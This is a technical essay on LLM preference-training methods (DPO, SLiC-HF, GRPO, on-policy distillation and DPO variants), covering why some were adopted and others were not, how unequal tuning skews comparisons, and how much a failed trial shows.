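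R1's success also made GRPO look more important than it may have been. Moonshot AI's reasoning model Kimi k1.5, released the same day as R1, used a different algorithm and came close to o1's results on several tests. A later study of reinforcement learning tricks, as summarized in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, found that PPO's ordinary loss without a value function could beat GRPO after two changes to how the program scales rewards and averages over tokens. Many groups may have chosen GRPO because the first convincing open model used it.

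The history of DPO's learning rate also repeats in the *Paper Index*, which turns published settings into code for TRL. A comment beside the GRPO example says that the *DeepSeekMath* paper doesn't specify its hyperparameters, and the example uses values from R1 instead. But the paper does give a learning rate of 1e-6, a drift penalty of 0.04, 64 answers per question and a batch size of 1,024. The same page suggests a learning rate of 4e-5 in an example for R1 and 3e-7 in one for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. The first is more than 130 times the second, and the page doesn't explain the difference.

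### On-policy distillation, from 2023 to 2025

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Usually the teacher writes the answers and the student learns from them by SFT. Because the student trains only on the teacher's text, its training never covers the situations that follow its own mistakes.

On-policy distillation has the student write the answers. The teacher then computes how likely it would have made each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. One common form minimizes

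$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. A 1,000-token answer gives the student 1,000 separate corrections. With GRPO, it would get one score for the whole answer.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described the method in June 2023 in a paper now titled *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. Google used it a year later in training its open Gemma 2 models. TRL had a trainer for it by November 2024, when the release notes for version 0.12.0 listed additions and fixes to it. But it remained a minor technique until 2025. Alibaba published its Qwen3 report that May, and in October Thinking Machines Lab reproduced and extended Qwen3's results in a widely read article.

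The Qwen3 Technical Report showed the advantage of on-policy distillation over reinforcement learning. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter student, reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6% on AIME 2024, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and reached 74.4%. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so it applies only to someone who already has a teacher.

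A lack of suitable teachers explains only part of the delay. The method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and the companies behind the strongest models of 2023 and 2024 provided at most a few of these probabilities through their paid services. The simplest form of the method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. But open model families met both conditions well before Qwen3. Llama 2 came in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters in 2023, and Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 offered an even wider range in 2024. Anyone with enough GPUs could have used the largest model in one of these families to teach a smaller one. Outsiders may mainly have lacked a reason to try until Qwen3's comparison with reinforcement learning gave them one.

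Missing software doesn't explain the last part of the delay well either. TRL's trainer was available for about half a year before Qwen3 and almost a year before the Thinking Machines article, without making the method popular. But a trainer that generates text slowly is of limited use for long reasoning answers, so better generation software may have contributed to the method's later adoption. By 2026 the method was standard. Lambert lists it among the core methods in his textbook, and according to TRL's page on the Python Package Index, the stable part of the library includes a distillation trainer that uses vLLM to generate the answers.

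### What the tools of 2025 and 2026 have made routine

By March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 75 training methods in TRL and 3 million downloads a month. The library's stable trainers covered SFT, reward models, DPO, GRPO and RLOO, a relative of GRPO that also uses no value function. They did not include PPO, the method the library was started for. A beginner can now run GRPO on a small model with QLoRA in a free online notebook, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. Tools such as RapidFire AI run several DPO configurations at once, even on a single GPU, and stop the poor ones early, which reduces the compute needed to tune DPO.

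Larger runs are less simple. Hugging Face's announcement of TRL v1.0 compares the library with its alternatives, four of which appear here.

| Framework | Burden of setting it up | Support for large models |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | Low, runs on one GPU | Several machines, but no built-in way to split each layer between GPUs |
| Tinker | Low, a paid cloud service | The service handles it |
| OpenRLHF | High, needs Ray, a system for coordinating many machines | Splits layers between GPUs when generating text |
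| veRL | Very high, needs Ray and a separate generation engine | Tested with 671 billion parameters |

TRL's developers made these judgments and had a reason to stress ease of use. But the pattern is plausible, and they concede that TRL is not the best at scale. A group that wants to train a model of R1's size without a paid service needs the tools that are hardest to run.

Generation still takes the most computing time. The R1 settings in Hugging Face's *Paper Index* have the model write 8,192 answers per round, each up to 32,768 tokens long, or as many as 268 million tokens before the next round can begin. Answers differ in length, so GPUs that finish early sit idle until the slowest ones are done. Asynchronous training avoids this by letting generation continue while the weights change. Several other frameworks already offered this in March 2026, when TRL had only an early design. Training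 agents that use tools takes even more computing resources, and TRL's notebook for it needs more memory than the free service provides.

Fast generation engines have also introduced an error that PPO's designers didn't face. The engine and the training program hold the same weights but calculate in slightly different ways, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. A difference of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, grows to a factor of 2.7 over 1,000 tokens. The algorithm assumes that the model being updated wrote the answers, and this is no longer quite true. One remedy multiplies each update by

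$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{engine}}},\,C\right),$$

which corrects for the mismatch but caps the correction at a limit $C$, such as 2. TRL now applies a correction by default. As with DPO's learning rate, the default spares users from having to know about the problem, provided that it suits their run.

Developers still have trouble telling whether a run is working. Hugging Face admitted in its TRL v1.0 announcement that training is "still too often driven by vibes", with people watching a curve rise and reading a few samples. It planned automatic warnings, for instance when all the answers in a group earn nearly the same reward or when the learning rate seems too high. Such warnings would have helped DPO's first users more than another variant of the loss. They would also reach many users, because popular tools such as Unsloth and Axolotl build on TRL and inherit its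 behaviour, though a bad default would spread just as quickly.

Better frameworks have helped less with producing rewards. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't check whether an answer is honest or a refusal was reasonable. To judge those, a group outside a large company still has to pay people or use another company's model.

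## Methods that were abandoned or never taken up

GRPO and on-policy distillation spread after each had been used to train a strong model, but some published methods were never used to train one. SLiC-HF, the closest of these to DPO, had good first results but never caught on. Researchers at Google posted the paper on 17 May 2023, twelve days before the DPO paper. Like DPO, SLiC-HF can train a language model directly on preference pairs, with a simple loss and no reinforcement learning.

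### How SLiC-HF works

SLiC stands for sequence likelihood calibration. In the original version, from *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (2022), a fine-tuned model writes several candidate answers to each prompt, and training makes the candidates that resemble a known good answer more likely than the others. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced resemblance with human preference. Their loss for one pair is

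$$\max\big(0,\ \delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{good}}\mid x).$$

The first part, a hinge loss, falls to zero once the chosen answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by the margin $\delta$, which the group set to 1. The second part is ordinary SFT on a good answer $y_{\text{good}}$, weighted by $\lambda$. It keeps the model from drifting, so SLiC-HF doesn't need a reference model and uses less memory than DPO.

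The table applies the first part to the invented preference pair used earlier to explain DPO, with $\delta = 1$ and DPO's $\beta = 0.1$.

| State of the model | log-prob. of chosen | log-prob. of rejected | SLiC-HF loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −40 | −38 | 3 | 0.69 |
| Moved the right way | −39 | −42 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Moved the wrong way | −43 | −36 | 8 | 0.97 |
| Both answers less likely | −41 | −46 | 0 | 0.40 |

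SLiC-HF compares the model's current probabilities for the two answers. Its loss starts high here because the model gives the rejected answer a higher probability. DPO measures how those probabilities have changed since training began, so its loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. Once the chosen answer leads by the margin, SLiC-HF stops updating the model on that pair, while DPO continues with smaller and smaller updates.

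Zhao and colleagues tried two sources of preference pairs. In one version, the SFT model wrote eight answers per prompt, and a separate ranking model with 11 billion parameters compared them to pick winners and losers. The other version, SLiC-HF-direct, used the human-labelled pairs as they were and is the closer of the two to DPO.

They tested both on the Reddit summarization task from OpenAI's 2020 work, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters. When people compared four summaries for each of 100 posts, they chose SLiC-HF's 73% of the time, the human-written one 13% and the SFT model's 5%. People also preferred SLiC-HF's summaries to those of OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model by 66% to 34%. But SLiC-HF's summaries were about four words longer on average, and the two models did about equally well when Zhao and colleagues controlled for length. Matching a PPO model eight times the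 size was still a strong result, though the small model had learned from a ranking model larger than either.

The direct version also did well. The ranking model placed its summaries above human-written ones 83% of the time, compared with 86% for the best version that used sampled answers and 45% for the SFT model. But its summaries kept getting longer throughout training, even as the loss fell as expected, and Zhao and colleagues got this result by using the ranking model to choose a checkpoint. The attraction of the direct version was that it didn't require training a ranking model, but a developer without one would have had trouble knowing when to stop training.

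The group suspected that the cause was training on answers that other models had written. The lack of a reference model may also have contributed. A longer answer has more tokens and so usually a lower total log-probability. When people prefer the longer of two summaries, SLiC-HF therefore has to raise that summary's probability a lot just to make up for its length. DPO's reference model cancels this disadvantage at the start of training.

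### Why DPO caught on and SLiC-HF didn't

Lambert wrote in an early edition of his textbook that SLiC-HF failed to catch on "due to a combination of luck and effectiveness". In a later edition he replaced this with "a combination of factors" and added that it is always hard to work out why people adopt a research method. Manning's *Direct-alignment algorithms*, the publisher's version of the chapter, calls DPO the first algorithm of its kind in its summary, which leaves SLiC-HF out entirely. (SLiC-HF's own claim to be first depends on the definition. *RRHF* (2023), which trains a model to rank several answers in the right order, came out a month earlier.)

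Some of the difference in uptake looks like luck, or at least presentation. DPO came with a derivation from the RLHF objective, a memorable subtitle and, within a month, code with a worked example for an open GPT-style model. Zhao and colleagues used T5, an older design, in Google's own training framework, while open developers were building chat models on LLaMA. They also tested only summarization, whereas the DPO paper included a dialogue test.

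Missing settings probably weren't the reason SLiC-HF wasn't taken up. The SLiC-HF paper gives its learning rate, 1e-5, in the main text, next to the 1e-3 that the group used for fine-tuning, so readers could easily see that preference training needed a much smaller value. The DPO paper gives its learning rate only in an appendix. SLiC-HF's clearer instructions didn't get it adopted, which suggests that few people even tried it.

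The case for effectiveness is that the best version of SLiC-HF was more complicated than DPO, and the equally simple version had the length problem. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, which all six SLiC-HF authors wrote with one other colleague, treats SLiC and DPO as attractive alternatives to RLHF. It says that SLiC learns from pairs written by the SFT model, while DPO learns from preference data without a reward model. This fairly described how people would use each method, and it made DPO sound like less work.

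Parts of SLiC-HF survived. Hugging Face offered the hinge loss as an option in TRL's DPO trainer, and Meta added an SFT term on the chosen answers when it trained Llama 3 with DPO. But the original SLiC-HF loss uses no reference model. TRL applies the hinge to DPO's log-ratios, which require one, and *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2025), which breaks ten such methods into components, lists SLiC-HF as using the SFT model as its reference. Some later tests of "SLiC" therefore test a hybrid, and a poor result for it wouldn't show that the 2023 method was poor.

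### The successors to DPO

After Zephyr, researchers published dozens of variants of DPO, and Zhao, Winata and colleagues note that each is claimed to beat the original. Four of the best known are IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO. In the table, $\Delta$ is the gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, and $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected answers.

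| Method | Loss on one pair | Reference model? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ | Yes |
| IPO | $\big(\Delta-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | Yes |
| ORPO | $-\ell_c-\lambda\log\sigma(\log o_c-\log o_r)$ | No |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_c-\ell_r)-\gamma\big)$ | No |
| KTO | None, since it scores single answers | Yes |

DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. To prevent this, IPO (identity preference optimization) sets a target for the gap, which is 5 when β is 0.1, and penalizes the model for overshooting as well as falling short. This should reduce overfitting when the labels always favour one answer.

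ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) merges SFT and preference optimization into one stage. The first term of its loss is the SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second compares the odds of the two answers, where $o=p/(1-p)$ and $p=e^{\ell}$ is a typical token's probability. ORPO uses no reference model, so a developer needs only one training run and one model in memory. SimPO, whose sensitive margin γ was described earlier, also drops the reference model but keeps SFT as a separate stage.

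KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) needs only single answers labeled good or bad, such as by a user's thumbs-up, instead of pairs of answers to compare. It pushes good answers above a moving baseline and bad ones below it. It is named after the psychologists who proposed that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Companies can collect these labels far more easily than paired comparisons, so KTO is useful even if it performs no better than DPO.

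These methods overlap more than their names suggest. Zhao, Winata and colleagues show that ORPO's preference term is close to DPO without a reference model. The term divides each log-probability by the answer's length and uses a β that varies from pair to pair. Dividing by length later became one of SimPO's main ideas, and Zhao and colleagues say the literature had missed the connection.

Most prominent uses of these variants involved the people who proposed them. ORPO's developers worked with Hugging Face and Argilla on Zephyr 141B, a chat model released in April 2024, and SimPO's developers released their own version of Google's Gemma 2 9B. IPO has no comparably prominent use. The evidence of adoption is weaker for these variants than it was for DPO by the end of 2023, when Mistral AI had used DPO independently. Others may have used the variants without saying so, since many companies don't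 disclose which loss they train with.

Individual components have spread further than the complete methods. According to Lambert, Liquid AI trained its LFM2 models in 2025 with a length-normalized version of DPO. Nvidia combined DPO with Binary Classifier Optimization, a relative of KTO, for Nemotron 3.

### Li's comparison of twenty variants

If the variants improved on DPO, their slow uptake would be a loss. Li (2026) tested whether they did in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model with DPO and 19 other losses, using five random seeds for each. Li evaluated the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the training problems. All runs used the same code, data and optimizer.

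No variant was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8% correct. ORPO scored highest at 53.9%, and SimPO scored lowest at 38.2%. Making 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would give about a 62% chance of at least one false positive, even if all the variants were equally good. Li therefore required a p-value below 0.0026, and ORPO's was 0.013. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse.

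"Not significantly better" is a weak statement here because DPO's scores varied so much between seeds that a variant would have needed a lead of roughly six points to count as significant. Li writes that five seeds gave an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but that can't be right, since ORPO's four-point lead wasn't significant. The experiment makes it unlikely that any variant is far better than DPO at these settings, but it doesn't rule out an improvement of three or four points, which most developers would be glad to have.

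Li's program also had a bug that kept the seed from reaching the code that shuffles the data, and 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same training loss on all five seeds. Yet every variant's reported accuracy varies across seeds, and Li doesn't explain how identical runs could differ in accuracy. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each and got the same order for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, with plain SFT ahead of all four at 54.4%. This supports the ranking, but the original 100 runs may amount to far fewer independent ones.

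#### One learning rate for all methods

The more basic limit is that Li tuned none of the methods. Li says each variant used its published defaults, but the paper lists the same learning rate (1e-6) and the same β (0.1) for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. Those values are sensible for DPO but not for SimPO. DPO multiplies β by a sum over the whole answer, while SimPO multiplies it by an average per token, which is far smaller. The SimPO paper used a β of 2 or more.

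SimPO may have done badly at 1.5 billion parameters because it was run with DPO's settings. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, the two answers' average log-probabilities must differ by 5 to meet SimPO's margin, so a typical token in the chosen answer has to be about 148 times as likely as one in the rejected answer. No sensible model can reach that gap, so training gives every pair almost the same weight until the end.

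The runs may also have been very short. Li describes 400 micro-batches per epoch for three epochs, with eight micro-batches per update. If so, each run made only 150 updates, and its learning rate times the number of updates was a twentieth of Zephyr's. SPPO and CalDPO were among the variants that scored above DPO, even though their training losses blew up. This suggests that the scores depended on something other than how well each loss worked.

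#### SimPO's reversal at seven billion parameters

Li also ran eight algorithms at up to four model sizes and found that SimPO ranked worst at 1.5 billion parameters but best at 7 billion.

| Training | 1.5B, full training | 7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

The figures are percentages of GSM8K problems solved, and the 1.5B column comes from the runs after the bug fix. Li attributes the reversal to model size, but at least two other things may have contributed. The larger model used LoRA at a learning rate of 1e-6, which is probably too low for LoRA. SFT gained 23 points on the smaller model but only 0.6 on the larger one, which is consistent with the larger model having barely trained. However, Li found almost no difference between LoRA and full training at 3 billion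 parameters.

The scoring also affected the results. Li's main test counts an answer only if it has exactly the right format. When a more lenient program looks for the answer anywhere in the text, SFT scores about 80.3% and SimPO about 80.9% at 7 billion parameters, so formatting accounts for nearly all of the nine-point gap between them on the main test. On MATH, a harder test, five methods trained at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another.

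Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point and that researchers should put their effort elsewhere. That may be true, but an experiment with one learning rate can't establish it. The experiment does show how the variants compare when a developer swaps one loss for another and changes nothing else, which is useful because many developers do that.

### Spangher and colleagues' equal searches

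In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, mostly at Google Research, tuned each of 17 algorithms separately. After talking to the methods' authors, they chose three settings to tune for each algorithm: the learning rate, the strength of the drift penalty, and one specific to the method. They tried three values of each setting, or 27 combinations per algorithm. The project took more than 3,500 runs and 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips, with Gemma models of 2 billion parameters.

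The next table shows how often a Gemma judge with 7 billion parameters preferred each trained model to the SFT model it started from.

| Method | Reddit summaries, % wins | Anthropic's dialogues, % wins |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

Each figure comes from 200 prompts, so the margin of error is about seven points. The judge agreed with the correct answer only about 70% of the time. Random judging mistakes pull win rates towards 50%, so the real differences could be larger than they look.

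This is the best evidence against SLiC-HF. Even after a search for good settings, it was no better than the SFT model on either task, including the kind of summarization on which Zhao and colleagues had reported strong results. But Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO, which collects new preferences as the model changes, and this may have given it an advantage that the 2023 method didn't have. They also varied the weight of SLiC's SFT term but not its margin. Li's results suggest that the hinge isn't the problem, because DPO with a hinge loss scored 49.9%, practically the same as ordinary DPO. If SLiC-HF is worse, the likelier causes are the missing reference model and the choice of pairs.

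Equal searches can still treat methods unequally. A method that works only in a narrow range of settings may fall between the values in a grid. The best learning rate was usually 1e-7, the lowest that Spangher and colleagues tried, so many of the methods might have done better with an even smaller one. (Their list of best settings also includes 5e-7, which isn't among the three values they describe, so the actual search was probably somewhat larger.)

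Despite their different designs, neither study found a variant reliably better than DPO. IPO matched DPO or came slightly ahead on one task in each study, but fell well behind on Anthropic's dialogues. Both studies found that GRPO, which trains on the model's own new answers, could beat DPO. In Li's study, a version of GRPO reached 58.0% at 1.5 billion parameters, about nine points ahead of DPO. Both also found that the ranking of methods changes with the task. Spangher and colleagues left out SimPO and ORPO, so the studies can't be compared on those methods.

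The *RainbowPO* experiments give a more favourable picture of the variants. Zhao, Winata and colleagues tuned DPO's and IPO's losses separately and found DPO's better on AlpacaEval 2, whereas the other two studies had mixed results for IPO. Adding a margin to DPO made it worse, but dividing by length helped, as did two other changes, one of which mixes the reference models implied by DPO and SimPO. Combining the three helpful changes raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-adjusted win rate from 22.9% to 51.7%, and they report that the combination beat all the existing variants they tested. If this holds up, DPO's loss can be improved, even though swapping in one variant at a time rarely improves it. However, the people who did the tuning had also proposed the winning method, which is a common problem in this literature.

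### How unequal tuning misleads

A researcher with a new method usually spends weeks adjusting it, then runs the older method once at its default settings. Suppose the two methods are equally good, and the scores of each vary across reasonable settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the researcher tries 16 settings for the new method and one for the old, the new method will appear about 3.5 points better on average, because the best of 16 settings tends to be that far above the mean.

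With the same numbers, a better method can look worse. Suppose the new method is truly 2 points better, but a sceptical group tries it once, at settings borrowed from a baseline that they have tuned over 16 runs. It will appear 1.5 points worse. Borrowed settings probably made DPO look worse than it was in the summer of 2023, when people reused recipes from PPO, and probably did the same to SimPO in Li's experiment. The damage can be greater than in this example, because a value that suits one loss may be far outside the range in which another works at all.

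Neglected baselines would explain how each new variant could beat DPO in its own paper when hardly any did in the comparisons by Li and by Spangher and colleagues. The same pattern appeared earlier in research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images. *Are GANs Created Equal?*, a 2018 study by Lucic and others that Li cites, found that most variants reached similar scores once each had enough tuning and restarts.

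Early papers on preference optimization often neglected PPO as a baseline. Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO model for their dialogue test. Zhao and colleagues thought PPO was too difficult to implement and tune correctly, so they compared SLiC-HF with summaries that OpenAI's model had written in 2020. This avoided a careless reimplementation of PPO, but the two systems differed in their base models as well as their algorithms.

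Giving every method the same number of trials is a reasonable remedy, but the number affects which method comes out ahead. Very few trials favour methods that work tolerably with poor settings, while many trials favour methods that score highest with their best settings. A developer who can run three trials and a laboratory that can run three hundred might correctly choose different methods from the same data. Papers that report only each method's best score are therefore of little help to the developer.

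### DPO against PPO

By 2024 researchers had started to test PPO more fairly. In April, Xu and others published *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, which examined why PPO did poorly in academic tests when companies had used it successfully. They found that PPO needed techniques such as large batches and normalized advantages, and that with these it beat DPO on every task they tried, including competitive programming.

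*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by Ivison, Wang and colleagues, made a broader comparison that June. It applied both methods to the same Tülu 2 model with 13 billion parameters, using the same pairs from each of five datasets. PPO had the higher average score across 11 tests on all five datasets, by a mean of 0.7 points. It did better on reasoning (by 1.3 points), safety (2.3) and coding (2.9), but worse on truthfulness (by 2.5). PPO-trained models were much more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain some of their lead.

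The choice of data mattered much more. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, and the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The SFT model scored 56.8 before DPO, so the worst datasets lowered its score.

This comparison also helps to explain DPO's slow start. On instruction-following tests, DPO raised the SFT model's score from 44.2 to 45.4 with Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues, and to 52.8 with the best version of UltraFeedback. A developer who used DPO correctly in the summer of 2023 would probably have had only data like Anthropic's, and could easily have concluded that the method did very little. Tunstall and colleagues didn't publish a run with older data. This later experiment used a different model but is a fair substitute, and it strengthens the case that UltraFeedback mattered at least as much as the learning rate to Zephyr's success.

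On UltraFeedback, PPO scored 62.2 and DPO 61.0. The difference was statistically significant, but it may not have justified the additional memory and software that PPO needs. PPO has room to improve that DPO lacks, since a developer can give it a better reward model. Replacing the reward model with one of 70 billion parameters raised PPO's score on grade-school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but its overall average rose only to 62.8.

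Ivison and colleagues report that tuning PPO's drift penalty was important. If DPO was tuned less carefully, that could partly explain its disadvantage. Spangher and colleagues tuned both methods equally and found DPO ahead, but they used an online version of DPO and much smaller models. The evidence therefore fits Lambert's summary that DPO is "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, but not the 2023 sceptics' view that DPO would fail at scale.

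### DPO in 2025 and 2026

DPO remains in wide use as one stage among several. Lambert lists four model families from 2025 that used it or a close variant.

| Model family | Date | How it used DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3, from Hugging Face | July 2025 | On reasoning traces, after SFT |
| Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI | November 2025 | On reasoning traces, after SFT |
| LFM2, from Liquid AI | November 2025 | Divided by length, before a final stage of reinforcement learning |
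| Nemotron 3, from Nvidia | December 2025 | Together with Binary Classifier Optimization |

LLM-jp-4 and Apertus 1.5 show that new models were still using it in 2026.

Developers also build preference pairs differently now. UltraFeedback's creators had GPT-4 score the answers. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 instead took the chosen answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The theory, which its proponents call delta learning, is that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than how good either one is. According to Lambert, the two groups arrived at the same pairing independently. DPO is now even cheaper to use than it was in 2023, because the developers assume the larger model's answer is better and don't need a judge to compare the two.

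DPO is no longer the leading method. In his 2026 course, Lambert calls it "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He suspects that DPO helps most in untidy training recipes such as Olmo's, where the data comes from many teacher models, and may do less in cleaner ones. He presents these ideas as hypotheses, which come from experience rather than a controlled experiment. Comparisons with PPO make them plausible, but those comparisons used models from 2023 and 2024, and nobody has published an equally careful one for the largest recent models.

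The final stage of *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from September 2026, uses the prompts from Anthropic's dialogues, the dataset in the DPO paper's chat test, but not the labelled pairs. The model being trained writes new answers, and a public reward model with 8 billion parameters scores them. In 2023, a smaller group without human labellers would have struggled to find a reward model good enough for this. The recipe still depends heavily on the reward model. With prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, the reward model's scores were unreliable, and the model being trained got worse at scientific reasoning and instruction-following.

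DPO seems to have been partly replaced by something better. The people who moved on from it had working versions and could name its weaknesses, such as its dependence on answers written in advance. Even in the comparisons where it came out slightly behind, it improved the models. Developers still choose it when they want a training stage that needs little compute and is fairly reliable.

The company that reportedly tried DPO in 2023 and decided against it is a different case, because there is no sign that it ever had a working version. In both cases a capable team tested DPO and chose another method, but the later decision is evidence about DPO's limits, while the earlier one may only reflect a poor learning rate or unsuitable data. Academic researchers had a similar experience with PPO before Xu and others worked out what it needed. So when a team drops a method, it matters whether the team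 ever got it to work.

SLiC-HF worked for the people who proposed it, but DPO displaced it before many others had tried it, so it fits neither description. Spangher and colleagues' results suggest that little was lost, but they came two years later and did not affect the outcome.

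## How much a failed trial shows

The company that reportedly tried DPO in 2023 and dropped it may have learned something about DPO, or only about its own settings. How much the failure shows about DPO depends on how likely the trial was to succeed if DPO worked. If the trial would probably have failed either way, its failure is hardly evidence against DPO.

Even a trial that follows the instructions can fail for this reason. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) reports that ORPO did badly on mathematics at its developers' recommended learning rate of 8e-6, but reached 76.9% accuracy at 7e-7, less than a tenth of that rate. A team that tried only the recommended rate might understandably have rejected ORPO by mistake.

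### A null result in Bayes' rule

Let $W$ stand for "the method works", meaning that at some setting within reach it improves the model by a worthwhile amount. Let $F$ stand for "the trial failed". Bayes' rule gives the belief that a reasonable person should hold after the failure:

$$P(W\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid W)\,P(W)}{P(F\mid W)\,P(W)+P(F\mid \text{not }W)\,P(\text{not }W)}.$$

The same rule is easier to use with odds:

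$$\frac{P(W\mid F)}{P(\text{not }W\mid F)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not }W)}\times\frac{P(F\mid W)}{P(F\mid \text{not }W)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the trial, and the second is the factor by which the trial changes them. Assume for now that a useless method always fails. The second fraction then equals $P(F\mid W)$, the chance that the trial misses a method that works. The odds stay the same if this miss probability is 1 and fall to a tenth of their earlier value if it is 0.1.

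A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and low power causes the same trouble in other fields. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023) looked at 15 effects from a large project that repeated cancer biology experiments. The project had treated the original results as null, and it counted 11 of the 15 as successfully replicated because neither the original nor the repeat was statistically significant. But a repeat with very few samples will nearly always pass that test. In one pair, both studies had a sample size of three and produced large, very uncertain estimates. Pawel and colleagues found that both studies had ruled out a sizeable effect in only 4 of the 15 pairs.

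### A search for the learning rate

Suppose, for illustration, that a method works only at learning rates from 3e-7 to 2e-6. A team draws learning rates at random between 1e-7 and 1e-3 on a log scale, so each tenfold step is equally likely. The full range covers four such steps and the working window covers 0.82 of one, so each draw has about a 21% chance of landing in the window. The probability that all $n$ draws miss it is $0.794^n$.

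| Draws | Chance that all miss | Belief after failure, starting from 50% | Belief after failure, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 44% | 76% |
| 5 | 32% | 24% | 56% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 28% |
| 20 | 1% | 1% | 4% |

One failed run is only slight evidence that a method doesn't work, but ten are fairly strong evidence. The last column is for someone who already had good reason to expect success, such as a sound derivation and respectable results from the method's authors. That person should still think the method more likely to work than not after five failures.

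All of this depends on the search range. If the team had searched only from 1e-5 upwards, every draw would have missed, and its belief would have stayed at 50% however many runs it did. Someone in 2023 who tried several learning rates near the usual default of 3e-4 was in roughly this situation. They could have put real effort into tuning and learned nothing about whether DPO worked.

In practice, nobody knows in advance where the window is. Suppose the team is 70% sure that its range contains the window. However many runs it makes within that range, the probability of missing the window can't fall below 30%, and belief that the algorithm works can't fall below about 23%. At that point, a few runs outside the range are more informative than another hundred inside it.

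Extra settings make the search harder too. If β also had to fall in a window covering a fifth of its range, only about 4% of random combinations would work. Ten draws would all miss 66% of the time, so ten failures would leave belief in the algorithm at 40%. It would take about 55 draws to learn as much as ten did when only the learning rate mattered. Spacing the values evenly, instead of drawing them at random, makes the search more reliable. When only the learning rate matters, five values evenly spaced on the log scale (2.5e-7, 1.6e-6, 1e-5, 6.3e-5 and 4e-4) can't all miss a window covering a fifth of the range.

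A trial can also fail with good settings if the data is too poor for any method to succeed or the test is too noisy to detect a real gain. Suppose a run with settings inside the window passes the test only half the time. There is then a 34% chance that all ten draws fail, and belief that the method works falls only to 25%.

None of these numbers are known for the company that dropped DPO. Someone who started at 50% would have dropped to 9% or lower after a careful search failed, but would have stayed at 50% after a failed search at the wrong learning rates.

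### Reporting by tuning budget

Outsiders could do this calculation if researchers reported how they searched, but most don't. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the range of settings searched.

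Dodge and colleagues propose that researchers report the best score one should expect after $n$ trials, for every $n$ up to the number they ran. Suppose the settings are random draws and $V$ is the score of one trial. The best of $n$ trials is at most $v$ only if all $n$ are, which has probability $P(V\le v)^n$. The chance that the best score is exactly $v$ is therefore $P(V\le v)^n-P(V<v)^n$, and the expected best is

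$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of }n]=\sum_v v\,\big(\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\big).$$

Here $\hat P$ is the share of the trials run that scored at most $v$, or below $v$. The team can compute the whole curve from runs it has already made.

If four runs scored 40, 44, 48 and 60, the formula for $n=1$ gives their mean, 48. For $n=2$ it weights the scores by 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, which gives 52. A reader with time for two trials should expect a best score of about 52, though a paper that reported only its best run would list 60.

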